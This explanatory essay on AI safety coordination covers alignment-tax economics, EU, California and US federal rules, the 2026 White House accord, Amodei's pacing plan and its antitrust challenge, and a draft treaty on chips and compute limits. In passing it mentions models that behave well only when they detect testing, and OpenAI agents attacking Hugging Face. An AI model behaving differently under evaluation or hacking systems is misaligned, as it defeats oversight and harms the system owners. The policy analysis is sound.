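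One way to reduce this danger is to let a wider group control the lead. Grace points to Bostrom's distinction between the people who build a system and the people who decide how to use it. A small team could build the system while a government, or a coalition of governments, decided how to use it. People in countries outside the coalition would still have no say.

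## The case for regulation and industry agreements

A company that is level with its rivals has no lead to give up for safety, but it can be careful without falling behind if all its rivals have to be careful too.

Suppose an unsafe AI service costs $100 to provide and a safe one costs $120. If only one company offers the safe service, it must either charge $20 more than its rivals and lose customers, or charge the same and earn $20 less. If a law makes every company offer the safe service, they all pay the extra $20, known as the alignment tax, and customers choose between them for other reasons.

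A common rule solves only the coordination problem Christiano described. The alignment tax remains, so prices rise, some customers use less AI, and investors probably earn less.

The rule also makes cheaper alignment methods a way to win customers. Without the rule, a company that cuts the cost of safety from $20 to $5 is still $5 more expensive than a careless rival, but under the rule it is $15 cheaper than everyone else. However, a company may look for the cheapest way to satisfy the regulator, which won't necessarily align its systems.

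### What makes companies comply

A mandate, such as a legal duty to test for certain dangers, works through the threat of punishment. A company that cares only about money will obey if:

cost of complying < chance of detection × penalty

If a safeguard costs $100 million and the regulator detects one violation in four, the penalty has to exceed $400 million.

Under a licensing system, a company has to show the regulator that its product is safe and get approval before selling it. The regulator therefore doesn't have to catch anyone who sells through normal channels. The drawback is that every product has to wait for approval.

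Liability makes a company pay for harm after it happens, but only if victims can show who caused the harm and the company has enough money. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that a company may give too little weight to catastrophes that would cost more than it owns. A company worth $50 billion that causes $1 trillion of damage can pay for at most 5% of the damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it far too little reason to prevent the disaster.

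An audit only produces information, which changes a company's behaviour if a customer, a court or a regulator acts on it. A voluntary pact depends on reputation and on each member's belief that the others will keep their word.

Developers can combine these methods. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes four versions of a scheme in which developers pause when tests reveal dangerous capabilities. In the loosest, pausing is voluntary and only public pressure enforces it. In the second, developers agree in advance on when they will pause. In the third, a single auditor tests every developer's models, and all the developers pause if one model fails. In the strictest, the law requires both the tests and the pause.

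### When companies keep a voluntary agreement

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper. They say a company cooperates if it keeps spending an acceptable amount on responsible development, however hard it competes in other ways. In their model of two companies, cooperating is rational if:

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

Here p is the probability that the other company cooperates by being careful. The company gets a if both are careful, b if only it is careful, c if only the other is careful, and d if both are careless. Cooperation becomes more likely if the companies trust each other more (higher p), gain more when both are careful (higher a), lose less by being careful alone (higher b), gain less by being careless alone (lower c), or expect a worse result when both are careless (lower d).

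Suppose two companies each choose whether to be careful. If both are careful, each gets 8, and if both are careless, each gets 3. If only one is careful, it gets 0 and its rival gets 10. For a company that thinks its rival will be careful with probability p, being careful is worth 8p and being careless is worth 3 + 7p, which is always more. Both companies therefore end up careless and get 3 each, although they could have had 8. If carelessness also brings an expected fine of 2.5, a company does better by being careful when it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be careful. If the expected fine is above 3, being careful is better whatever the rival does.

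Trust therefore matters most when the penalties are weak. A voluntary pact has no fines, but its members can let outsiders check their work, which raises p, or refuse to deal with a member that cheats, which lowers c. Askell and colleagues add that companies cooperate more easily when they deal with one another repeatedly, because each can retaliate later.

Askell and colleagues compare two industries that regulate themselves. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects American nuclear plants and spreads good practice, while the chemical industry has a programme called Responsible Care. People generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful. Askell and colleagues suggest this may be because the institute has an agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government agency that can monitor the scheme and impose real sanctions.

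### The rules in force at the end of 2026

The European Union has the strongest powers. Its AI Act placed duties on developers of general-purpose models from August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes a model has if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand access to a model, order its developer to withdraw it, and impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The law sets no fixed delay, because developers don't need permission before they release a model. It mostly imposes a development tax, in the form of extra staff and testing.

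California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts most of its duties on developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, release a report with each new frontier model, and report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a similar purpose. The Decoder classifies both laws and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency measures.

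Europe's maximum fine is much larger than California's. For a company with $40 billion in revenue, it would be $1.2 billion, so a $100 million safeguard would be worth buying if it cut the chance of that fine by more than about 8 percentage points. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, so avoiding a single fine would never justify the expense. California also lets each developer write its own plan, and a developer doesn't have to buy a safeguard it never promised.

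The US federal government relies on voluntary measures. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order for government review of powerful models before release. According to PPC Land, an earlier draft allowed 90 days for this review, but the final version allows 30, after the industry objected. Fortune reports that Trump had cancelled an earlier signing because he didn't want to endanger the American lead over China.

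A 30-day review is a long delay in an industry where the median top-ranked model holds first place on Epoch AI's index for about seven weeks. If every developer waited 30 days, the ranking would stay roughly the same. But the review is voluntary, so a developer that takes part can lose more than half of its time in first place to one that doesn't.

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new legal requirements. Each company agrees to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and put an independent committee of its board in charge of the process.

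These commitments cost salaries and auditors' fees, which are small sums for companies of this size. The accord doesn't set a minimum level of safety or require anyone to delay a release. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common auditor or testing method, so one company could be far more careful than another even if both kept their promises. The accord does say that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

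### Two proposals to slow down together

The accord followed two requests for something more demanding. On 28 July, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported 1,134 signatures at launch, including those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and two of its other founders. The blogger Simon Willison later put the total at 1,324 and listed OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as a signer. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

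The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the speed of automated AI development, but it doesn't yet ask anyone to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signers acknowledged that slowing down alone would put any laboratory at too great a disadvantage, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped with the wording. The letter is good evidence that people inside the companies see the same problem as Christiano, but agreeing to develop these controls is much easier than agreeing to use them.

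Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that AI progress was speeding up because AI had begun to help build its successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents could have been catastrophic if the agents had been more capable. He wanted developers to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, without stopping training altogether. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

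His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its training as well as its finished models.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

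Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The evaluators would cost money, but they would be valuable mainly for letting rivals verify one another's promises, which raises p in Askell and colleagues' terms. The second step's limits on progress would impose most of the tax, and Amodei argued that coordination would let companies accept it without losing commercial advantage.

Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed the call but thought research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also endorsed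 a version of the call. These endorsements differ in substance. If Musk's companies withheld products but kept improving their models internally, they would lose some sales without giving safety researchers much more time.

Dario Amodei doesn't think voluntary action is enough. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an American Conservative article that opposes his plan, quotes him as saying that regulating all American frontier developers would be most effective because it would cover those who won't cooperate. He wanted companies to set standards in the meantime because laws take too long to pass.

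In November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He calls for risk assessments, tests and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier more generally. He reported that evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. For a careful company, the speed limit is the most important addition. If the law required only risk assessments, a rival could write them quickly and carry on, and a speed limit removes the advantage of doing so.

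Amodei also describes a way for good practices to spread without legislation. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. This may well work for practices that are less of a burden to a company than losing good staff. It seems less likely to work for a practice that would delay every model by six months, and Amodei still asks for legislation.

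### Whether competition law forbids a slowdown

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. A promise by rivals to improve their products more slowly closely resembles such an agreement. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that courts could treat it as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. Existing exemptions, including one for joint research, give only partial protection.

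*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern inside frontier laboratories that even working together on safety would attract regulators' attention, and notes that Anthropic had asked for official guidance on what was allowed. Felstead warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (June 2026) that competition law might prevent a coordinated pause.

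The first lawsuit came six days after Amodei's September essay. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, alleging that they agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. The plaintiffs want an injunction and triple damages. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's public reply as an acceptance, and their complaint contains no leaked documents.

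Amodei had written that some safety discussions would need a narrow waiver from competition law. Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one, and OpenAI's policy chief said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs use this as evidence that the companies knew the risk and went ahead, but they don't claim the companies' safety concerns are fake.

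Concern for safety may not be much of a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering association's ban on competitive bidding, although the association argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The court held that competitors couldn't defend a limit on competition by arguing that competition itself was unsafe. An AI company would have to show that its case was different.

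Competition law protects contests that help consumers, such as price wars, but Askell and colleagues explain that a race to cut safety spending can harm both the public and the companies, so cooperation can make economic sense. Judges still have to apply the law as it stands, however, and a group of dominant companies would also benefit from spending less on research in the name of safety. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse.

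Competition law is a serious obstacle to Amodei's second step if companies act by private agreement, but a much smaller one if Congress legislates, because companies that each obey a legal speed limit on AI development don't need to agree on one among themselves. Competition law also interferes least with the forms of cooperation that require the least sacrifice from companies, such as publishing safety research that anyone can use.

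### What aviation and medicines have in common

Aircraft makers and drug companies carry large safety costs without losing their markets to careless rivals. An American airline can't carry passengers in a new type of airliner until the Federal Aviation Administration has certified the design. For each failure that could destroy a large airliner, the manufacturer must show that the chance is around one in a billion per hour of flight. This takes years of analysis and testing.

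Even if it were cheaper, an uncertified airliner would be almost useless to an airline, because regulators would ground it, insurers wouldn't cover it, and other countries wouldn't let it land. Airliners are huge and few companies buy them, so nobody could run a passenger airline in secret for long.

Medicines reach millions of buyers through a small number of gatekeepers. Since 1938 American law has required manufacturers to show that a new drug is safe before they sell it, and since 1962 they have also had to show that it works. In 2020 Olivier Wouters and colleagues estimated the median cost of bringing a new drug to market at about $985 million, including failed trials. Much of this pays for finding useful drugs and proving that they work, so not all of it counts as a safety tax. Some patients buy unapproved drugs online, but pharmacies, hospitals and insurers generally won't supply or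 pay for them.

Drug companies, like AI developers, gain by being first, yet they don't race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability, self-regulation and customers' choices have together raised the minimum level of safety to one most people accept. Patents also help by giving a company years of protected sales to recover its costs, but an AI developer that spends an extra year on alignment gets no such protection.

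Anthropic has used aviation as a model for regulating AI, and The Decoder describes its proposal for a regulator that could block the release of dangerous models. The comparison supports the claim that buyers will accept a large tax if every legal supplier charges it. But it also suggests that regulators often learn from disasters what to require. The 1938 drug law followed the deaths of more than a hundred people who had taken a poisonous medicine, and aviation safety has improved through lessons from crashes. An AI regulator could learn from small failures in the same way, but not from one that caused human extinction.

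The Boeing 737 MAX shows how a good regulatory system can weaken under competition. Boeing was hurrying to match a new Airbus model, and the regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work. After two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, American authorities grounded the aircraft for 20 months, and the affair cost Boeing roughly $20 billion. The regulator could still impose a large penalty after its checks had failed because it controlled whether the aircraft could fly.

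### Developers outside the rules

Askell and colleagues warn that companies can relocate, so countries might compete to offer the loosest regulation. A law can prevent some of this by covering any model sold in a country, wherever its developer is based. The EU's AI Act covers American and Chinese developers that put models on the European market, just as American drug law covers foreign manufacturers. Under such a law, a developer that moves abroad can escape the alignment tax only by giving up that market.

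This does not help with a model that nobody sells. A laboratory can use a dangerous system internally, including to build the next one, the use that worries Amodei most. California requires large developers to send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from internal use, but this requirement does not let officials stop that use.

Open-weight models are harder to control because anyone can download and run them. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have recently been about four months behind the best closed ones. If an American law delayed every closed model by two months, the gap that customers see would shrink to two months. A six-month delay would put open-weight models two months ahead, and a law meant to bind all competitors equally would instead put American companies at a disadvantage.

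The gap would shrink more slowly if open-weight developers depend on copying American models, as in Greenblatt and Larsen's argument about theft. Amodei wants to prevent such copying, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also supports restricting sales of advanced chips to China. According to Willison, Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models. But without a ban, American buyers can still switch to a foreign model built without the safeguards, unless the law restricts which models they may use. Banks and hospitals would probably obey such a restriction, but it wouldn't stop criminals from running a downloaded copy.

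Gaps in regulation matter more for some kinds of disaster than for others. A rule that covers 90% of the market removes most of the pressure towards a gradual loss of human influence, but developers in the other 10% can still build a catastrophic system. Only an agreement that includes foreign developers can close this gap.

### Paperwork and the people who write the rules

A company can comply with a transparency law by describing its tests and reporting its accidents, and still build a misaligned system. Nobody has a test that reliably shows whether a very capable model is aligned. A model may behave well only when it detects that it is being tested, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. Askell and colleagues warn that regulators who can't measure a risk may be too strict or too lenient, and that badly designed rules can make the public less safe.

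Making companies keep their published promises encourages them to promise less, since that reduces their legal risk. Reports are still useful if they let the public compare companies or help lawmakers write stronger rules later. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei argued that transparency alone was no longer sufficient. The American laws now in force support his view, because they make careless development easier to notice but hardly more expensive.

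Many critics distrust the people proposing the stronger rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can produce a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. *The American Conservative* argues that the plan would create a cartel, because new companies couldn't afford to comply.

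Fixed compliance costs favour large companies. A $10 million bill is 0.025% of revenue for a company that earns $40 billion, and 20% for one that earns $50 million. California's $500 million threshold spares smaller companies most of this expense. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's proposal also has thresholds. These would eventually depend on what a model can do instead of the computing power used to train it, because dangerous models will probably become cheaper to train. A small company with a dangerous model would then have to pay for compliance even if it earned very little. This would be hard on the company, but an exemption would allow the kind of cheap, unsafe supplier that the rule was meant to remove.

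Keeping evaluators independent is harder, because an evaluator that depends on a developer for income has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic's proposal would require evaluators to have no financial ties to the developer, and would rate and assign them so that companies couldn't choose the most lenient one. The White House accord contains no such system.

Incumbents can also use their influence to weaken rules. People who wanted a smaller burden, including the venture capitalist David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, raised the objections that shortened the federal review from 90 days to 30. A speed limit that held back the leading companies would burden them far more than the audits they have already accepted. Supporting such a limit in a binding law, with penalties large enough to matter, would be much better evidence of their intentions than signing a voluntary accord.

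## The case for international agreement

A government that makes its own AI companies accept the alignment tax can't make foreign companies do the same. It therefore risks being overtaken by a less prudent country, as Christiano warned. An international agreement would remove this risk if each government could check that the others were also restraining their companies.

If countries can reliably check each other's compliance, the size of the alignment tax matters much less, because countries that all accept it don't fall behind one another. This is true even of the largest tax, which is not building the system. Citizens would go without whatever benefits the system might have brought, but their governments would not have to choose between losing those benefits and being defeated by a rival.

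Without reliable checks, an agreement could be worse than none, because a country that kept its word would fall behind one that cheated. Suppose a cheat needs b months to build a forbidden system in secret, other countries need d months to discover the project, and they need another r months to stop it. The agreement protects them only if:

d + r < b

If one party's secret project takes a year, the others could spend eight months finding it and three months stopping it. If the project takes six months, it would finish before they found it.

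### A draft agreement against superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has published one of the most detailed proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty with commentary on each article.

Every member would promise not to build artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI so far beyond humans that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody knows how close a developer can safely come to such a system, so members would have to stop well short of it. The agreement would halt the advance of general-purpose AI, potentially for decades, whereas the AI Futures Project's Plan A would slow AI development. People could keep using the systems they already have.

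The limits depend on the total number of calculations a developer uses to train a system:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² calculations | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | The developer submits its code and data, uses only approved methods, and needs written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10²³ | Banned |

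These limits are low enough that the ban would have covered the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations to train. The main threshold in EU law is 10 times as high as the ban's, and the one in Californian law is 100 times as high. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a system can do, but nobody can reliably predict a system's abilities before training it. They set the threshold low to leave a margin for error, and would allow exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

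The United States and China would run the agreement through a council that other countries could join later. Both would have to consent to every council decision, and either could veto decisions of the technical body that carries out the work. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries stopped but everyone else continued, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Scher and colleagues therefore want nearly every country to join. Members would get security and supervised access to AI infrastructure, and countries that refused would face sanctions.

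Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI, burden industry, expose some secrets to inspectors and create powers that authoritarian governments could abuse. It would also end the American lead in AI, which may be the hardest consequence for the United States to accept because China has no such lead to give up.

Scher and colleagues think a halt is worth these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable and believe developers are not on course to align a superintelligence. Someone who expects automated researchers to solve alignment in a few years has much less reason to accept a halt lasting decades. Scher and colleagues, like their institute's leaders, doubt that such researchers would be both capable and trustworthy enough to do this.

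### Why inspectors would look for chips

AI chips are much easier to control than algorithms, which can fit in an email, or datasets, which anyone can copy. Chips are expensive physical objects, and most come from factories in Taiwan. A frontier developer needs thousands of them, which together use a lot of electricity.

Under the draft, any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a facility that its government had declared. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. Governments would have 120 days to find and move the chips, and would then update their lists at least every 90 days. They would have to give two weeks' notice before moving any chips, and count a broken chip as working until the technical body certified its destruction.

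The limit of 16 follows from how fast the chips work. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10²² calculations, so they would need almost two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴. A hidden cluster of 16,000 H100s could reach that level in less than a day, and could complete a run of 10²⁶ in about ten weeks. Other countries would be very unlikely to discover and stop the run in that time, so they need to find the chips before anyone starts using them.

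Tracking new chips would not be enough, because the danger depends on how many chips are hidden, even if they are a tiny share of the world's total. Scher and colleagues would search for existing chips using sales records, mandatory reporting, electricity data, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. They don't think voluntary declarations would work, because each side would assume the other was hiding some chips.

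After finding the chips, inspectors would still have to determine whether they were running an existing model, which the agreement allows, or training a new one. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips will eventually make this distinction, but at first they want inspectors to have continuous physical access.

### How better algorithms erode the limit

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable systems with fewer calculations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number needed for a given level of capability falls threefold every year. If a system needs C₀ calculations today, then after t years it will need:

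C(t) = C₀ / 3ᵗ

A run that needs 10²⁶ operations today would therefore need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. It would fall below 10²⁴ after about 4.2 years, when the ban would no longer cover it, and below 10²² after about 8.4 years, when the developer would no longer have to report it.

The limit on undeclared chips would erode just as quickly. To give the same protection, it would have to fall from 16 H100s to fewer than two after two years, and to less than one after three. The technical body could keep lowering the limits, but it would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this is possible and think it would be wrong anyway.

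They therefore want to restrict research into better training methods as well. If the restrictions reduced the yearly improvement from threefold to 1.5-fold, the 10²⁶ run would stay above the 10²⁴ limit for about 11 years. With an improvement of only 10% a year, it would stay above the limit for about 48. A single discovery could still undo much of this. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the calculations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of normal progress.

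A ban on research is much harder to verify than a limit on chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them and for governments to encourage whistleblowers. But AI systems may soon be able to do the research themselves. If Amodei is right that AI has begun to help build its successors, a government could avoid these interviews by giving the banned research to AI agents.

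Scher and colleagues say that once developers have trained a system able to automate much of AI research, governments will have to control how people run AI as well as how they train it, which would require far more intrusive inspections. In 2025 they thought their proposed agreement would be sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but warned that delay could make it inadequate.

### Whether restraint only delays the danger

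Yudkowsky objects that restraint by the largest developers only postpones the deadline unless hardware and software progress both stop everywhere. Otherwise, falling costs would bring a dangerous system within reach of smaller developers.

Suppose a dangerous training run costs $1 billion today, and the price of computing falls by 30% a year. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, the same run will cost about $700,000 in five years, which many small companies could afford. Even if algorithms stopped improving, it would cost only about $170 million by then.

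The agreement drafted at Yudkowsky's own institute largely answers him, since it restricts research everywhere and tracks new chips from the factory, but it doesn't close the factories. Scher and colleagues considered a stricter version that would scrap the chips and shut down the industry that makes them, but they chose the milder one so that people could keep using today's AI. Under the stricter version, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild, giving others plenty of time to intervene.

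A delay can still be very valuable if people use it well. The agreement would have succeeded if researchers found a reliable and cheap alignment method before it collapsed. Yudkowsky's objection is much stronger against a plan that offers only restraint.

### Enforcement and deterrence

Inspections can expose a secret project, but they can't stop a government that breaks the rules openly. Under the draft, members would first use diplomacy, export controls and sanctions. If these failed, they could take stronger action to disrupt the project, after a dispute-settlement process meant to prevent needless attacks.

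Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang suggest that the threat of sabotage could restrain governments by itself. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. If one state seems close to building AI that would let it dominate the others, a rival can sabotage the project, for example with a cyberattack. Each state knows this, so it has less reason to try to build such AI.

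Proponents of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) present it as a situation that may soon exist between major powers and that governments should learn to keep stable. They say they are not calling for attacks. They distinguish MAIM from a pivotal act because it relies on weapons that states already have rather than on a powerful new AI.

MAIM has the great advantage that nobody has to sign anything. But states still need to know what their rivals are building, so it doesn't remove the need for detection. The threat is also weaker than the nuclear one. Suppose a successful project is worth 1,000 to a state, and sabotage would cost it 100. If q is the chance of sabotage, the project is worth attempting whenever:

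(1 − q) × 1,000 > q × 100

The state will go ahead unless it thinks sabotage is more than about 91% likely. If failure meant a nuclear war and a loss of 100,000, a 1% chance of war would be enough to deter it. A state that loses a data centre can also build another and try again.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as a promising alternative to a race, partly because it slows both sides. But the paper argues that deterrence is unlikely to halt AI progress permanently and risks military escalation. If developers protected their projects well against cyberattacks and other sabotage, missile strikes would be the only threat left, and governments would be in a dangerously unstable position.

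Deterrence would probably work better with an agreement. With a limit of 10²⁴ calculations, a government at least knows which projects others will regard as a threat. Without a shared limit, one government might attack a project that its owners consider harmless, or fail to notice one that it should have stopped.

### What earlier treaties suggest

Governments have accepted limits on dangerous technologies before, with very mixed results:

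| Treaty | Cost of compliance | Ease of detection | Record of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (1987), on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer | Fairly low, because industry could develop substitutes | High, because the gases show up in air samples | Smuggling in the 1990s and illegal production of CFC-11 in the 2010s |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Low for states that had nuclear weapons | Very low, with no inspections | A huge secret Soviet programme |
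| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | High for states that felt threatened | Good at declared sites, poor at secret ones | Secret work in Iraq, Libya, Iran and North Korea |

The Montreal Protocol is the most successful of the three. Rich countries helped poorer ones pay for substitutes, and members restricted trade with countries that stayed out. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising, although countries claimed to have stopped making it. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese government acted.

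The Soviet Union helped create the Biological Weapons Convention, then expanded its weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. The treaty gave nobody the right to inspect weapons or vaccine laboratories, which can look very much alike.

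Nuclear inspectors have an easier task than AI inspectors would, because making material for a bomb usually takes large and unusual facilities. Scher and colleagues count more than 700 declared sites under international monitoring. Even so, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors regularly visited its declared facilities. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it and tested a bomb in 2006. But far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than many people feared in the 1960s.

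An agreement to halt advanced AI would probably require its members to give up more than any of these treaties did. Large training runs resemble nuclear work because they need special equipment that is hard to hide, but research into algorithms is closer to biological weapons work. The Iraqi case supports Scher and colleagues' plan to search for undeclared chips as well as inspect the sites governments declare.

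The success of the Montreal Protocol supports Christiano's view that a lower alignment tax makes coordination easier. Companies gave up ozone-depleting chemicals partly because they had substitutes to sell, and an alignment method with a low tax would similarly give AI developers a substitute for unsafe methods.

An agreement on AI may also have less room for failure than earlier treaties. The ozone layer can recover even if a few factories keep making banned chemicals, and the world has so far survived the spread of nuclear weapons to four more countries. Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence built outside the agreement could be as dangerous as an all-out nuclear war.

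### Technologies that societies declined to pursue

In her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace of AI Impacts challenged the common assumption that no society would give up a technology as valuable as advanced AI. She listed technologies that people slowed or abandoned despite strong reasons to continue, including human cloning, geoengineering, nuclear power and much medical research. American regulators blocked human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year.

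Grace's best example for this debate is the genetic modification of humans. She thinks it could make a country more competitive, yet countries have barely pursued it, even without an explicit agreement. When a scientist in China edited the genes of babies, Chinese authorities imprisoned him.

Some of these restraints were probably mistakes, but they show that people don't always build whatever would be useful or profitable. Governments can reject a technology because it frightens or disgusts voters, even if a rival might use it.

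The comparison with AI is weaker in other ways. A genetically modified child would take about twenty years to become a productive adult, so no government has to worry that its rival will gain a decisive advantage next year. AI already has a large industry with a strong interest in continuing. Several countries expanded nuclear power while others abandoned it, and such partial restraint can't prevent a disaster caused by a single AI developer.

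### Where the United States and China stand

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments are not ready to sign their draft agreement. They propose to reach the agreement in stages, starting with measures that make each country's activities more visible and build trust. By December 2026 the United States and China had made a modest start on this.

During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the U.S. and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to create a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The next exchange in the dialogue is due in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because Trump prefers that term for AI in general, while China calls them the "AI Dialogue".

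The AI incident channel planned by the US and China could stop a government from mistaking an accident for an attack. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests it might be used when an AI agent from one country breaks into computers in the other. He says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree on which were serious enough to pass on.

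*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. This could be an important step, since governments can't hold each other to a safety standard without some agreement on how to measure it. But exchanging methods doesn't oblige anyone to use them.

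Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might hold AI back, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day Trump said he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what they would be or when the two countries would negotiate them.

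Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this promise. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be very difficult, because an inspector can't tell by looking at the outside of a missile launcher whether a person or a program gives the order to fire.

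The United States still treats chips mainly as a way of staying ahead. It has restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced processors in overseas data centres, and Trump said after the Shenzhen meeting that he wanted China to get only older chips. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, by contrast, Chinese inspectors would have regular access to American data centres, and any large training run there would need their approval.

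Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A country in China's position may see a freeze as making its disadvantage permanent, while the leading country sees it as giving away an advantage.

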